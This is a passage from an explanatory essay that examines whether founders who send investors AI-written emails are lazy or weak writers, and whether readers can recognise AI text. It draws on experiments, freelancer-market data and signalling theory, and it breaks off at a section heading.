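A founder's email to an investor is more personal than a batch of marketing emails but less personal than a birthday message. The founder writes to Graham individually and wants him to take an interest in her, but they have no friendship for her to neglect. Liu's result therefore applies to her only to the extent that Graham sees the email as a personal gesture.

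### Paying to punish AI users

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would give up money to punish someone for using an LLM, rather than asking for opinions on a questionnaire, which cost nothing to give.

They first recruited 143 people to count emojis in five grids, such as the frogs in a grid that also contained broccoli. Each correct count earned 20 pence. Most of them could press a button to see an LLM's answer, and the researchers had chosen grids for which that answer was correct. They then gave 491 other people, a representative sample of the UK population, 40 pence each. These people could keep the money or spend some of it, with no benefit to themselves, to reduce the £1 bonus of someone in the first group who had got all five grids right. Each penny spent cut the bonus by five pence, so 20 pence eliminated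 it.

Each participant decided how to treat 13 kinds of counter, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision. Some decisions were about counters whose button presses the researchers had recorded, and others were about counters who had reported their own use.

| Grids solved with the LLM | Share of bonus destroyed, recorded use | Share of bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
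| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who relied on the LLM for every grid, at a cost to themselves of about 7 pence. They also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of people who counted the grids themselves and never had the LLM button, so LLM use accounts for roughly 26 of the 36 percentage points. The median participant destroyed 20% of the full LLM user's bonus, and a harsher minority pulled the average up.

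People who said they had not used the LLM lost slightly more than people whose records showed they had not, 11.5% against 9.7%. Niszczota and Grützner think this is because participants suspected some of the denials. The difference is small, and those who denied using the LLM did not fare significantly worse than counters who had no access to one. The researchers also note that counters in this group had to say whether they had used the LLM, while most people in ordinary life say nothing, and that a denial listed among several admissions may have attracted extra suspicion. These results do not show whether an honest label helps the sender of an email.

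A counting task is good for isolating effort. Every counter had a perfect score, so participants could not have been punishing bad work. Nobody had deceived anyone about who produced a count, and participants could learn nothing about a counter from a count of frogs. Most plausibly, they objected to the counter earning the same money for less work. In line with this, they rated counters as lazier the more those counters used the LLM, and participants who gave higher laziness ratings destroyed more money. The researchers warn that participants may have adjusted their ratings to justify having just destroyed the money.

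But the counters had no obligation to do the counting themselves, since the researchers offered them the button and paid for right answers however they got them. The people who destroyed the bonuses never received the counts and had lost nothing. Their behaviour shows that some people resent a reward that comes without effort, even when the rules allow it. A founder who spent a week on her own pitch might feel the same about a rival who used Claude. Graham's position is different because he receives the email.

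The task also leaves out most of what makes an email good or bad. A founder who saves time on sentences can spend it checking her sales figures, but counting frogs offers no similar way to improve the substance of the work. Niszczota and Grützner caution that the penalty may differ for creative or personal work, where people may value the human contribution more.

Participants who regularly used LLMs punished heavy use less severely, while an affinity for technology made no detectable difference. If the same is true of investors, we can infer little from Graham's enthusiasm for AI about how he would judge a founder's effort. How often he uses an LLM for his own work would be a better guide.

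### Identical work and visible use

AI users might get poor ratings because observers assume that their work is worse. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, ruled this out by showing 1,026 engineers the same Python code and varying only the description of how another engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

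All the reviewers worked at one company, according to the extract in Machine Learning Times, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Any penalty from engineers is still surprising, because few professions have adopted AI so widely. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) cites a survey in which 98% of respondents said they had adopted AI for coding or were exploring it. However, the experiment concerned competence rather than diligence, so it bears more directly on Graham's remark that senders of AI-written email can't write well unaided than on laziness.

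Atlassian, a company that sells workplace software, showed identical work to 961 American office workers and reports that they rated colleagues who disclosed using AI as "10 times lazier". They were also 24 percentage points less likely to recommend those colleagues for prominent projects. The "10 times" figure could be accurate even if most people considered neither colleague lazy, for example if 20% called the AI user lazy and 2% called the other colleague lazy.

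Workers know about these judgements and change their behaviour to avoid them, which sometimes makes their work worse. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. An HR specialist's ratings would help decide which 30% of them got a second job at double the pay. Some freelancers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

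When freelancers' reliance on the AI was visible rather than private, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, although everyone had been told that accuracy would decide the ratings. Those whose reliance was visible put slightly more effort into their first answers, spending about two seconds longer on them, but those answers were no more accurate.

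To find out what the freelancers were afraid of, Almog also asked them after the task which trait the public feedback should praise: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also mention how much they relied on AI, more than twice as many chose confidence. So they seem to have worried mainly about appearing to lack confidence in their judgement, rather than about appearing lazy.

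The freelancers had reason to worry. Almog later had returning workers rate one another and gave them a financial incentive to favour whoever would be most accurate. They marked a worker down slightly more for using the AI's advice three extra times than for getting one answer wrong. In a job where the employer wants only correct answers, this penalises workers for being efficient.

### Workslop

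The accusation of laziness is much stronger when the effort the sender saves becomes work for the reader. Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp coined the word "workslop" for this in September 2025. They describe it as material that "appears polished but lacks real substance", as quoted in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as poorly checked AI output that takes colleagues significant effort to interpret or correct.

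Suppose a manager asks for a two-page comparison of suppliers and receives nine pages of smooth prose without the prices. The employee has saved an afternoon, and the manager now has to find the prices. Here the third step of the accusation is easy to defend, because the employee had agreed to do the comparison and was being paid for it. Whether the employee was lazy or careless still depends on whether they read the document and what they noticed. An employee who noticed that the prices were missing and sent it anyway was lazy. One who never read it was careless, and probably lazy as well, since reading it was part of the job. One who read it closely and thought it was good showed poor judgement.

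An AI-written email can impose the same kind of burden on a smaller scale. If a founder uses AI to turn six bullet points into four paragraphs, Graham has to work out what the six points were. Sending him the bullet points would have taken less effort for both of them, so the problem with the email is not simply that she put too little work into it.

BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took about two hours on average to deal with. 404 Media's *AI 'Workslop' Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that recipients came to see the senders as less creative, capable and reliable.

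From these answers, BetterUp calculated that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or about $9 million a year for an organisation with 10,000 workers. The two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who receive workslop, since the total for all 10,000 workers would be more than $22 million. Both figures depend on people's memory of how long they spent on a document that annoyed them.

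The survey has a more basic weakness as evidence of laziness, because it relies only on recipients' accounts. They judged whether a document was AI-made and whether it lacked substance, and the researchers did not watch anyone write one. Axios quotes the researchers saying that a reader begins "to wonder if the sender simply used AI" instead of thinking it through. That suspicion may well be right, but it does not show that the sender was lazy. Offices produced long, empty reports before LLMs existed, and we cannot tell from the survey how much worse the problem has become. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in a large estimate, because it presents workslop as a leadership problem that its own coaching platform can solve.

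### Tyler Cowen on what AI use reveals

In *AI is about to expose you*, a column for The Free Press that he excerpted on his blog on 1 December 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that AI use reveals many people "not to be frauds but simply lazy". He says they hand AI their homework and work assignments, or problems they should have thought about a little first. They often don't revise or even check the output, which suggests to him that they "only ever cared about submitting work that is passable".

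Cowen's argument is better than the claim that using AI is itself a sign of laziness, because he says users ought to check the output and treats the carelessness of not checking as evidence of laziness. He also thinks that AI use can reveal good qualities, such as curiosity when a friend asks an LLM about the history of the street they are walking along. He finds what most of his friends ask about "pretty heartening".

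Cowen is right to separate laziness from fraud, because a founder could be guilty of either without the other. She might spend two hours getting an LLM to imitate her style so that Graham won't notice, which is deceptive and quite hard work. Or she might forward its first draft with a note saying that an LLM wrote it, which is lazy but honest.

Cowen offers observations rather than data. He writes that you can see this side of people's character if you "hang out with these AI users for a while", long enough to see what they ask and whether they check the answer. Graham sees only one finished email, which could look almost the same whether the founder approved it at a glance or spent an hour correcting it.

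### From a common judgement to a correct one

Most of the experiments could not have shown whether observers were right about AI users, because the users were invented. Reif and colleagues made up their employees, and Liu made up the friend. Niszczota and Grützner used real people, and those who pressed the button for every grid did less counting. Observers could therefore be right that these people made less effort but wrong to call them lazy, since the rules allowed the button. In the code experiment, women and older engineers received a larger penalty than others for the same code with the same stated origin. A difference in effort can't explain that, so at least part of the penalty was prejudice.

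Observers also miss much of the work that AI users do. In *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, Wu and Jiao (2026) point out that coworkers can see that someone uses AI, but can't fully see the work of writing instructions, sifting and verifying the output, and correcting mistakes. In their survey of 375 coworkers, people who saw a colleague as working closely with AI were less willing to help that colleague, partly because they thought the colleague was lazy, but more because they suspected the colleague was using AI to avoid responsibility.

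Using AI also doesn't reliably mean working less. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that programmers still have to adapt and test what the tools produce, and that in some workplaces AI has increased the pressure to work faster. Reif told Dolan that some employees probably use AI because they are motivated to get more done, and that colleagues then judge them less motivated.

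Other evidence supports the charge of laziness. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* discusses a field experiment called "Falling Asleep at the Wheel", in which recruiters with a better AI put less effort into assessing job applications than those with a worse one. In the British experiment on political paragraphs, too, writers mostly left the AI's text unchanged. That may have been reasonable, since they often preferred it to their own, but they clearly did less writing.

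Even if AI makes some people lazy, using it may not be much of a sign of laziness. It is a sign only if lazy people use AI more than others do. Suppose that 20% of founders are lazy, and that 90% of the lazy ones and 10% of the rest have an LLM write their emails. Out of 100 founders, 18 lazy and 8 diligent ones would send AI-written emails, so if Graham called all the senders lazy, he would be right about 69% of them. If the habit spread to 60% of the diligent founders, the senders would include 18 lazy founders and 48 diligent ones, and he would be right about only 27%. That is barely better than the 20% he would get right by calling every founder lazy.

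These numbers are invented, and none of the studies measured the real ones. A researcher could start by recording how long founders spend on emails with and without an LLM, and how much of that time goes to checking facts. Even complete records would not settle how much effort a founder owes an investor she has never met.

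## What an AI-written pitch reveals about its sender's ability

Graham's other two charges concern ability. He says that founders who send him AI-written emails can't write well unaided, or feel they can't, and that any teenager can get AI to write for them. The claim about teenagers gives him no reason to think less of a founder than of a stranger, because he learns nothing about a founder from an email that any teenager could have produced. Graham says he does think less of these founders, so he needs the claim that mostly poor writers send such emails, which is harder to establish.

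### Costly signals

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence (not Rhys Spence, who writes for Brighteye) published a theory of when people can judge someone's hidden quality from what that person chooses to do. Galdin and Silbert (2025) note in *Making Talk Cheap* that researchers have since applied it mostly to education.

An employer can't see how able an applicant is, and learns little from the applicant's own assurance, because anyone can give one. But if a degree takes much less work for able students than for less able ones, able people may find it worth earning while others don't. The employer can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. Earning such a degree is a costly signal, an act that reveals a hidden quality because it is harder for people who lack that quality.

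An email to an investor can work in the same way. Suppose 100 founders want Graham to read their emails, and 20 of them are able. A good email takes an able founder one hour to write, but takes the others five, because they first have to work out things an able founder already knows. If every founder is willing to spend up to three hours to have Graham read their email, only the able founders will write good emails. Graham then receives 20 good emails and can tell which founders are able without knowing anything about their companies.

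A good email signals ability only if able founders can write one in less time than the others. If it took everyone two hours, all 100 founders would send one, and Graham would learn nothing about their ability from the 200 hours they spent. The signal would also fail, even without AI, if the reward were too large. If having Graham read an email were worth six hours of work, the 80 founders who need five hours to write a good one would send one too.

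Now suppose an LLM lets everybody write a good email in five minutes. All 100 founders send one, and Graham's odds stay at 20%, the same as before he opened any of them. In this situation, "any teenager can do that" is exactly right.

The able founders are worse off than before, even though the email now takes them less time to write. If Graham still has time for only 20 emails and picks them at random, each founder has a one in five chance of being picked. Being picked is worth three hours to a founder, so the chance is worth 36 minutes on average, or 31 after subtracting the five minutes of writing. An able founder used to come out two hours ahead, so she has lost about an hour and a half. Each of the other founders used to get nothing and has gained about half an hour.

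### When an AI style counts against the sender

In this example, everyone sends an AI-written email, so Graham has no reason to think less of someone who does. He would have a reason if he could recognise AI-written text and able founders were less likely than others to send it. The table shows what he could infer about the same 100 founders, depending on who uses AI.

| Who uses AI more | Able founders using AI (of 20) | Other founders using AI (of 80) | Share of AI-written emails from able founders |
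|---|---|---|---|
| The less able | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| Neither group | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| The able | 16 | 40 | 29% |

Able founders might use AI more simply because they are busy, and an AI style would then be a mildly good sign.

By ignoring AI-written emails, Graham could help make using AI a sign of low ability. Once founders know that he stops reading, they gain nothing by sending an AI-written email. Writing a good email in their own words still takes able founders one hour and the others five, so able founders write their own, and a good email again indicates ability. So the rule could be sensible for Graham to announce, even if the emails that prompted it came from founders as able as any others. But it works only if founders know about it, he can recognise AI-written text with few mistakes, and less able founders can't easily make AI-written text look human.

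There may already be an easy way to fake the signs of human writing. La Nación's *Las erratas, nuevo símbolo de prestigio* ("Typos, the new status symbol") describes an app called Sinceerly, which adds typos to polished text and removes greetings. Its creator, the Harvard Business School student Ben Horwitz, used it to write to five chief executives and got four replies. Five emails are too few to show that the app helped, but if software can easily add typos, they can't remain a reliable sign of effort for long. Julio Alonso, who teaches AI at the Spanish university UNED, told the newspaper he had to resist giving higher marks to essays with spelling mistakes, because the mistakes look like evidence of effort. A colleague's response implied that students already know this.

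Mentioning a stranger's career in an email once showed that the sender had taken the trouble to look it up, but it can now suggest that AI wrote the email. The angel investor Zach Holman writes in *As Someone Who Has Written This Blog Post,* (2026) that such openings now arrive almost daily. Holman takes being told about one's own job as proof that no human wrote the email. An odd shared memory, such as a drunken conversation about plants at a conference in Kraków, still works on Holman, who admits that the sender could have invented it.

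*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) uses an economic model to illustrate how using the same tool can be a bad sign in one market and a good sign in another. Applicants send letters to an employer who can't see which of them used AI, and the tool saves less able applicants more effort than it saves able ones. In one outcome, the less able pay for AI, the able write by hand, and the letters are equally good. The able could write better letters, but standing out from their AI-assisted rivals would take more effort than the recognition is worth. In that outcome, an employer who secretly found out who had used AI could identify every less able applicant.

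In another outcome, the less able send only a basic letter, and the able pay for AI to help write an impressive one. A reader who secretly knew who had used AI could then identify the able. Which outcome occurs depends partly on what the AI company charges. Vaccari's model contains no data, so it can't establish which outcome is closer to Graham's inbox, but it does show that Graham's inference requires evidence about who uses AI as well as a theory of signals.

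### Startup pitches with and without ChatGPT

The closest test of Graham's situation is an experiment by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* In spring and summer 2023, they recruited 343 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half were entrepreneurs with experience in retail or education, and the rest had worked in data science or management consulting. Each person wrote one pitch in the field they knew and another in the field they didn't, trying to sound like an expert in both. They wrote each pitch alone and could then rewrite it with ChatGPT.

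The researchers recruited another 801 people with experience investing or hiring in these fields. Almost all of them judged eight pitches each, knowing which ones the sender had written with ChatGPT. In each of the 6,440 evaluations, they estimated the probability that the sender had experience in the field. The researchers then compared these estimates with the senders' actual experience.

ChatGPT made the pitches look better and more alike. Average ratings rose from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and the language went from roughly the level of a high school senior to that of a college senior. Experts' lead over non-experts shrank from 0.18 points to 0.13. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate. Evaluators seem to have noticed, because they would have paid $39.37 per pitch for a background check or market research, up from $37.27 without ChatGPT.

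The loss of accuracy is less clear than those percentages suggest. The rise of about 4% in evaluators' uncertainty about senders is solid. The 9% refers to the squared difference between each estimate and the truth, measured in proportional terms. In ordinary units, the average rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. The distribution of errors explains the discrepancy. With ChatGPT, the share of estimates that were almost exactly right fell from 22% to 19%, but the share that were badly wrong also fell, from 17% to 16%, because evaluators had become more cautious and made fewer confident judgements.

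The evaluators were not very good at judging expertise to begin with. Half the senders were experts, so answering "50%" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT. Over the whole experiment, they put the chance of expertise above 60% for 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the non-experts'. Graham has read founders' emails for two decades and may well do better. But if the pitches contained so little information about expertise, ChatGPT could hardly have removed much of it.

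The results support Graham's remark about teenagers better than his remark about people who can't write. Evaluators liked the pitches improved with ChatGPT more, but they gave senders the same average chance of being experts, 45%, whether or not they had used it. They had no good reason to think less of those who did, because the researchers had offered ChatGPT to every sender. The founders who email Graham choose for themselves whether to use AI, and the experiment can't show whether those who do differ from those who don't.

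The ChatGPT version was also always a second draft, which may explain part of its higher rating. The senders earned about $12 an hour and had no company at stake. They used the 2023 version of ChatGPT. A better model might narrow the gap between experts and non-experts, or it might reward those who know what to ask for.

### When AI makes ability easier to see

Cowgill and colleagues also worked out mathematically when AI should help evaluators. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort and expertise, whatever AI adds, and luck. The most important factor is the covariance between the sender's expertise and the amount AI adds. A positive covariance means that AI adds more to experts' pitches than to non-experts', and a negative one means the reverse.

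Suppose an expert's pitch would score 6 without AI and a non-expert's would score 4. If AI adds one point to the expert's and three to the non-expert's, both score 7 and nobody can tell them apart. If it adds three to the expert's and one to the non-expert's, they score 9 and 5, and the expert is easier to spot than without AI.

In principle, evaluators could also benefit if AI helped non-experts so much that their pitches surpassed those of experts. If AI added nothing to the expert's 6 but raised the non-expert's 4 to 14, a very polished pitch would be a sign of inexperience. Graham treats the "hard-hitting journalistic style" in roughly this way. Cowgill and colleagues consider this case less likely in practice, because AI would have to barely help experts or even make their pitches worse.

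An example from art shows AI helping an expert more than a novice. The science broadcaster Cleo Abram, who has no training in art, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results. AI improved both people's work, but it improved the artist's more, because the artist could ask for specific techniques and draw comparisons from art history. The demonstration involved only one artist and one novice, but it suggests a reply to "any teenager can do that": a teenager can get something out of the tool, though perhaps not as much as an expert would.

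In the experiment, ChatGPT's effect on evaluators' accuracy depended on where the senders came from. For senders in English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts (a covariance of −0.034), and evaluators' errors rose by about 19%. For senders in countries such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, it helped experts more (+0.056), and errors fell by about 16%.

The researchers' explanation is that questioning ChatGPT and noticing its mistakes takes some command of English. An education entrepreneur in Poland may struggle with English in general but know the English names of the software that schools use, which helps with both tasks. Someone with equally weak English and no experience in education lacks even that vocabulary. Consistent with this, experts from these countries changed their pitches more than non-experts did when given ChatGPT.

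The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the overall loss of certainty. When the researchers used evaluators' uncertainty as the measure, the difference between the two groups of countries was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. Ratings of pitches from non-English-speaking countries also improved less than ratings of the other pitches, which the model did not predict.

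### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

Real job applications show a similar loss of information. On Freelancer.com, people post descriptions of small jobs, such as a change to a website, and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert obtained the company's records of about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They used an LLM to score how well proposals fitted the job, mainly by looking for evidence that the freelancer had read the description and understood the task. Freelancers who pasted in an old proposal almost word for word got no points for tailoring.

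Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employers valued a tailored proposal highly. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when winning bids averaged $113. By spring and summer 2024, the same relative advantage was worth only about $15.

Tailoring had been a useful signal even though freelancers spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the job description and writing the proposal. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if they got the job, were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. In 2024, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. The time a freelancer spent still predicted a good result, but employers couldn't observe it.

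The proposals' scores varied more widely in 2024 than before, so the proposals had not all come to look the same, the way the pitches in the ChatGPT experiment tended to. Employers could still see that one proposal fitted the job better than another, but they had less reason to care about the difference.

Galdin and Silbert found no clear evidence that employers before ChatGPT valued a combination of correct English, a professional tone and mentions of relevant skills and experience. Employers did value applications tailored to the job. If investors are similar, Graham has mainly lost evidence that a founder thought about why she was writing to him, and whether she can write well unaided would matter less.

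Galdin and Silbert estimated who loses when proposals become uninformative by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulating it with proposals that revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed such a change in real hiring. Galdin and Silbert had no direct measure of ability, so they inferred it from the prices and effort that freelancers chose. The simulation also assumes that proposals lose all their value, whereas employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailoring.

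In the model, able freelancers lose for much the same reason as able founders do in the example of the 100 founders. They can no longer set themselves apart, and because they tend to have higher costs, they can't easily win by charging less. Visible facts such as reputation and country help them little, since these explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers end up about as well off as before, because they get less able freelancers but pay about 5% less. Graham wouldn't be compensated this way unless founders also offered him a larger share of their companies for the same money.

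### Who uses AI to write applications

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications sent through the same website over eight months around 19 April 2023, when it introduced its AI writing tool without warning. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. The researchers measured tailoring by how closely the distinctive words in a cover letter matched those in the job description, and counted a callback whenever an employer started a private conversation with the applicant.

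After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the change came within a month. The link weakened by 51% among employers who had hired someone on the site shortly before the launch, and by 28.5% among the rest. Experience of how applicants used to write seems to make readers more suspicious, and Graham has more of that experience than most readers.

Tailoring lost about 70% of its value in letters written with the tool, and it also lost 36% in letters written without it. Some of those letters may have come from ChatGPT, but the loss probably also affected freelancers who wrote every word themselves. A founder who writes a thoughtful email unaided may get less credit for it than she would have in 2021, because investors now receive so many emails that look thoughtful.

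The study also contains some of the best evidence on Graham's claim that people who use AI can't write well unaided. Freelancers whose earlier letters were the least tailored improved the most when they got access to the tool, which fits his suspicion. But weak writers were not especially likely to use it. Among freelancers with access, adopters and non-adopters had previously written about equally tailored letters and won jobs about as often. The clearest difference was that adopters applied for many more jobs. An employer who learned that an applicant used the tool would therefore have learned little about that applicant's earlier writing or success.

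An unedited letter is slightly more informative. Freelancers sent over three quarters of their AI-written letters within a minute of generating them. Among the weaker writers, whose earlier letters were less tailored than the median, 68% took less than a minute on average, compared with 51% of the better writers. If the two groups were equally large, about 57% of those who habitually sent unedited letters would be weaker writers. If Graham judged founders this way, he would be wrong about 43% of those he took to be weak.

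The same freelancer was also more likely to get an offer after spending longer on an AI draft. About three extra minutes was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, which is large compared with the average chance of 0.44%. But freelancers may edit more carefully when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the offers.

Freelancers bidding for small coding and marketing jobs differ from founders, and matching the words of a job description is a narrow kind of writing skill. Founders who care about Graham's opinion may also behave differently now that he has published it. Even so, a reader who assumes that AI users are weaker writers needs evidence, and the freelancers' records provide very little.

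### What readers use instead

After the AI tool arrived, employers relied less on cover letters and more on work histories. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger. They found no change in the number of jobs filled, the number completed, or pay. The fall in pay that Galdin and Silbert simulated therefore did not appear in the first five months, when freelancers used the tool for only about 17% of applications and employers had other information.

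This shift benefits established freelancers at the expense of newcomers. Cui and colleagues warn that it could do more harm where good records are scarce, such as in college admissions or hiring for a first job. A first-time founder is in a similar position. Investors can look up a repeat founder's previous companies, but a student with a good idea and no contacts may have only an email to offer.

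Investors can also ask for evidence that is harder for AI to supply. Cowgill and colleagues asked people what they would use besides text. Those hiring most often chose interviews, and those investing most often chose market research. Vaccari's model includes evidence of this kind, such as a work trial supervised by the employer. If applicants can provide enough of it, the able ones can prove themselves regardless of what AI does to cover letters, but if they can provide only a little, some of the less able may still pass for able.

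Such evidence takes the reader's time as well as the sender's. If Graham gave each of the 100 founders a 20-minute call, he would spend more than 33 hours finding the 20 able ones. He used to be able to do most of this sorting by the quality of their emails, which took the founders' effort rather than his. Refusing to finish AI-written emails takes him much less time than making calls, which may be a large part of its appeal.

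Readers may also fall back on prejudice. Wright told Columbia Business School that evaluators without reliable signals might rely on gender, race or where someone studied. Galdin and Silbert's estimates lend this concern some support. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com were much less willing to hire people from South Asia than similar applicants from elsewhere, even after adjusting for employers' beliefs about applicants' ability. A tailored proposal helped an able programmer in Pakistan overcome some of that reluctance, but it now helps less.

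### Able founders who write badly

The argument so far depends on the assumption that able founders write good emails more easily than others do. That is reasonable for an email that requires knowledge of a market, but much less so for prose style. *Ghost Framing Theory* (Nyilasy, 2026) describes Gary Johnson III, cofounder of a company that ages cold-brew coffee in whiskey barrels, who used ChatGPT to write an entire application for a competition with a $35,000 prize. A judge who found out would have learned that Johnson was short of time, or perhaps disliked filling in forms, but not much about whether people would buy the coffee.

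Graham could point out that founders have to persuade customers, employees and other investors, often in writing, but writing is still one useful skill among several, and a cofounder can supply it. Even if he were right that every founder who sends an AI-written email writes badly, he would still need to show that bad writers make bad founders. None of these studies followed founders long enough to find out. Cowgill and colleagues measured whether senders had industry experience, and Galdin and Silbert measured whether freelancers finished small jobs.

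Founders who write in a second language have the strongest complaint against Graham's inference. Suppose that five of the 20 able founders know their markets as well as the rest but speak little English, so a good email takes them four hours instead of one. They would spend at most three hours to be read, so they don't write. Every good email Graham receives still comes from an able founder, so the signal looks perfect to him, and he never learns about the five he missed.

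AI could bring them back, but how much that helps Graham depends on who else it lets in. An LLM that writes the whole email for anyone lets in the five able founders along with the 80 who had little to say. A tool that only corrects or translates English would help the five but do little for the others, whose difficulty was working out what to write. This may partly explain why ChatGPT improved screening for senders from non-English-speaking countries. Wright says the aim is to find out whether AI can help people who have a great product or idea but lack the English to convey it.

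Research on résumés also supports the distinction between correcting and composing. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton studied jobseekers on an online labour market similar to Freelancer.com who received automated help with their résumés. The tool mainly corrected spelling and grammar, and did not generate text as an LLM does. Cui and colleagues report that it improved jobseekers' chances of finding work without making employers less satisfied with the people they hired.

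If mistakes in a résumé reliably indicated a worse worker, correcting them should have led employers to hire people who disappointed them. Apparently it didn't, so the mistakes may have been hiding ability. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that this result conflicts with the theory of costly signals, but it is easy to reconcile with their own finding that employers put little value on correct English.

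The résumé study concerns AI-assisted writing, so it does not show that Graham would be equally satisfied with founders whose emails were written entirely by an LLM. It does suggest that the able founder with weak English should write down her own points, in whatever language she thinks in, and have the model translate or correct them. Her email would then still contain what she knows about her market, which the other 80 founders would find hard to match.

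## Whether readers can recognise AI-written text

Ignoring AI-written emails helps Graham find able founders only if he can tell which emails those are. In the posts that Willison copied, Graham says he knows because founders never used to write that way. He could still mistake a founder's own writing for an LLM's and ignore her email, or fail to recognise an LLM-written email and spend the time he meant to save.

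### Tells

A tell is a feature of style that leads a reader to think a text is AI-written. Graham's best-known example is the word "delve". In April 2024 he posted on X that he had noticed it in an email proposing a new project to him. At the time, ChatGPT used the word far more than most people did. Many Nigerians replied that it is an ordinary word in the formal English they learned at school.

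Graham and the Nigerians could both be right, because how reliably a word indicates AI use depends on how often the writers in question use it without AI. Suppose "delve" appears in 100 of every 1,000 AI-written emails but in only 5 of every 1,000 that people write themselves. If Graham receives equal numbers of each, 95% of the emails containing the word are AI-written. If the people writing to him use "delve" in 50 of every 1,000 emails they write themselves, the figure falls to 67%.

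The "hard-hitting journalistic style" that Graham describes in his 2026 posts runs through a whole email, so it is harder to remove than a single word. Others have described narrower signs. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and frequent use of the word "quietly". Danco cites Claude writing "Give the pruning logic real attention" where a person would write "Pay attention to the pruning logic".

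Danco guesses that an LLM, which writes one word at a time, tends to choose openings that leave more ways to finish the sentence, and that "Give" leaves more than "Pay". This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a model trained only to predict human text would use each phrase about as often as people do. Habits that people don't share probably come more from the later stage of training, when developers reward some answers over others.

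There are several recognisable AI styles, and a reader who has learned ChatGPT's habits may not notice Claude's. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies, then asked leading models to name the company behind each text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model did better than 35% on texts from the other eight companies. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's texts for Claude's, perhaps because Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K3, had trained it on Claude's output.

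Tells also become less reliable once people know them. Danco jokes that he wants to call something "load-bearing" but can no longer use the word. A founder who has heard that "quietly" looks suspicious can delete it from an AI-written email, and another who reads a lot of AI text may start using it in emails she writes herself.

### What "never knowingly" leaves out

Graham can't judge from experience how well he recognises AI-written emails, because he learns that an email was AI-written only when he notices it. He remembers the ones he missed as written by people, and a founder has little reason to tell him after a good meeting that Claude wrote the first message. He doesn't learn about his false positives either, because a founder whose email he stops reading halfway doesn't find out why and can't correct him. One Useful Thing's *Choosing to Stay Human* describes a similar habit in a heavy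 user of AI, who skips posts even on interesting topics when an internal "AI detector" goes off. That reader also doesn't find out whether the skipped posts were AI-written.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a reader flags 80% of AI-written emails and 5% of human-written ones. On average, 100 emails would produce these results:

| AI-written emails out of 100 | Emails he flags | Human-written emails among those | AI-written emails among the rest |
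|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 2 | 12 of 50 |
| 40 | 35 | 3 | 8 of 65 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 2 of 87.5 |

If 60 of the emails are AI-written, he is right about 48 of the 50 he flags, but nearly a quarter of the emails he trusts are also AI-written. If only 10 are AI-written, he flags 12 or 13 and is wrong about more than a third of them, even though he is just as good at recognising AI writing. As AI writing spreads, he can be more confident about the emails he flags, but a larger share of the emails he trusts will be AI-written.

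The share of founders' emails written by AI is unknown. Pangram, which sells detection software, analysed more than a million LinkedIn posts and classed over 40% of those longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated, according to PYMNTS's *Tech's Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable*. If the share is similar for founders' emails, the reader in the table would be wrong about roughly one in twelve of the emails he flags.

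### Experiments with human readers

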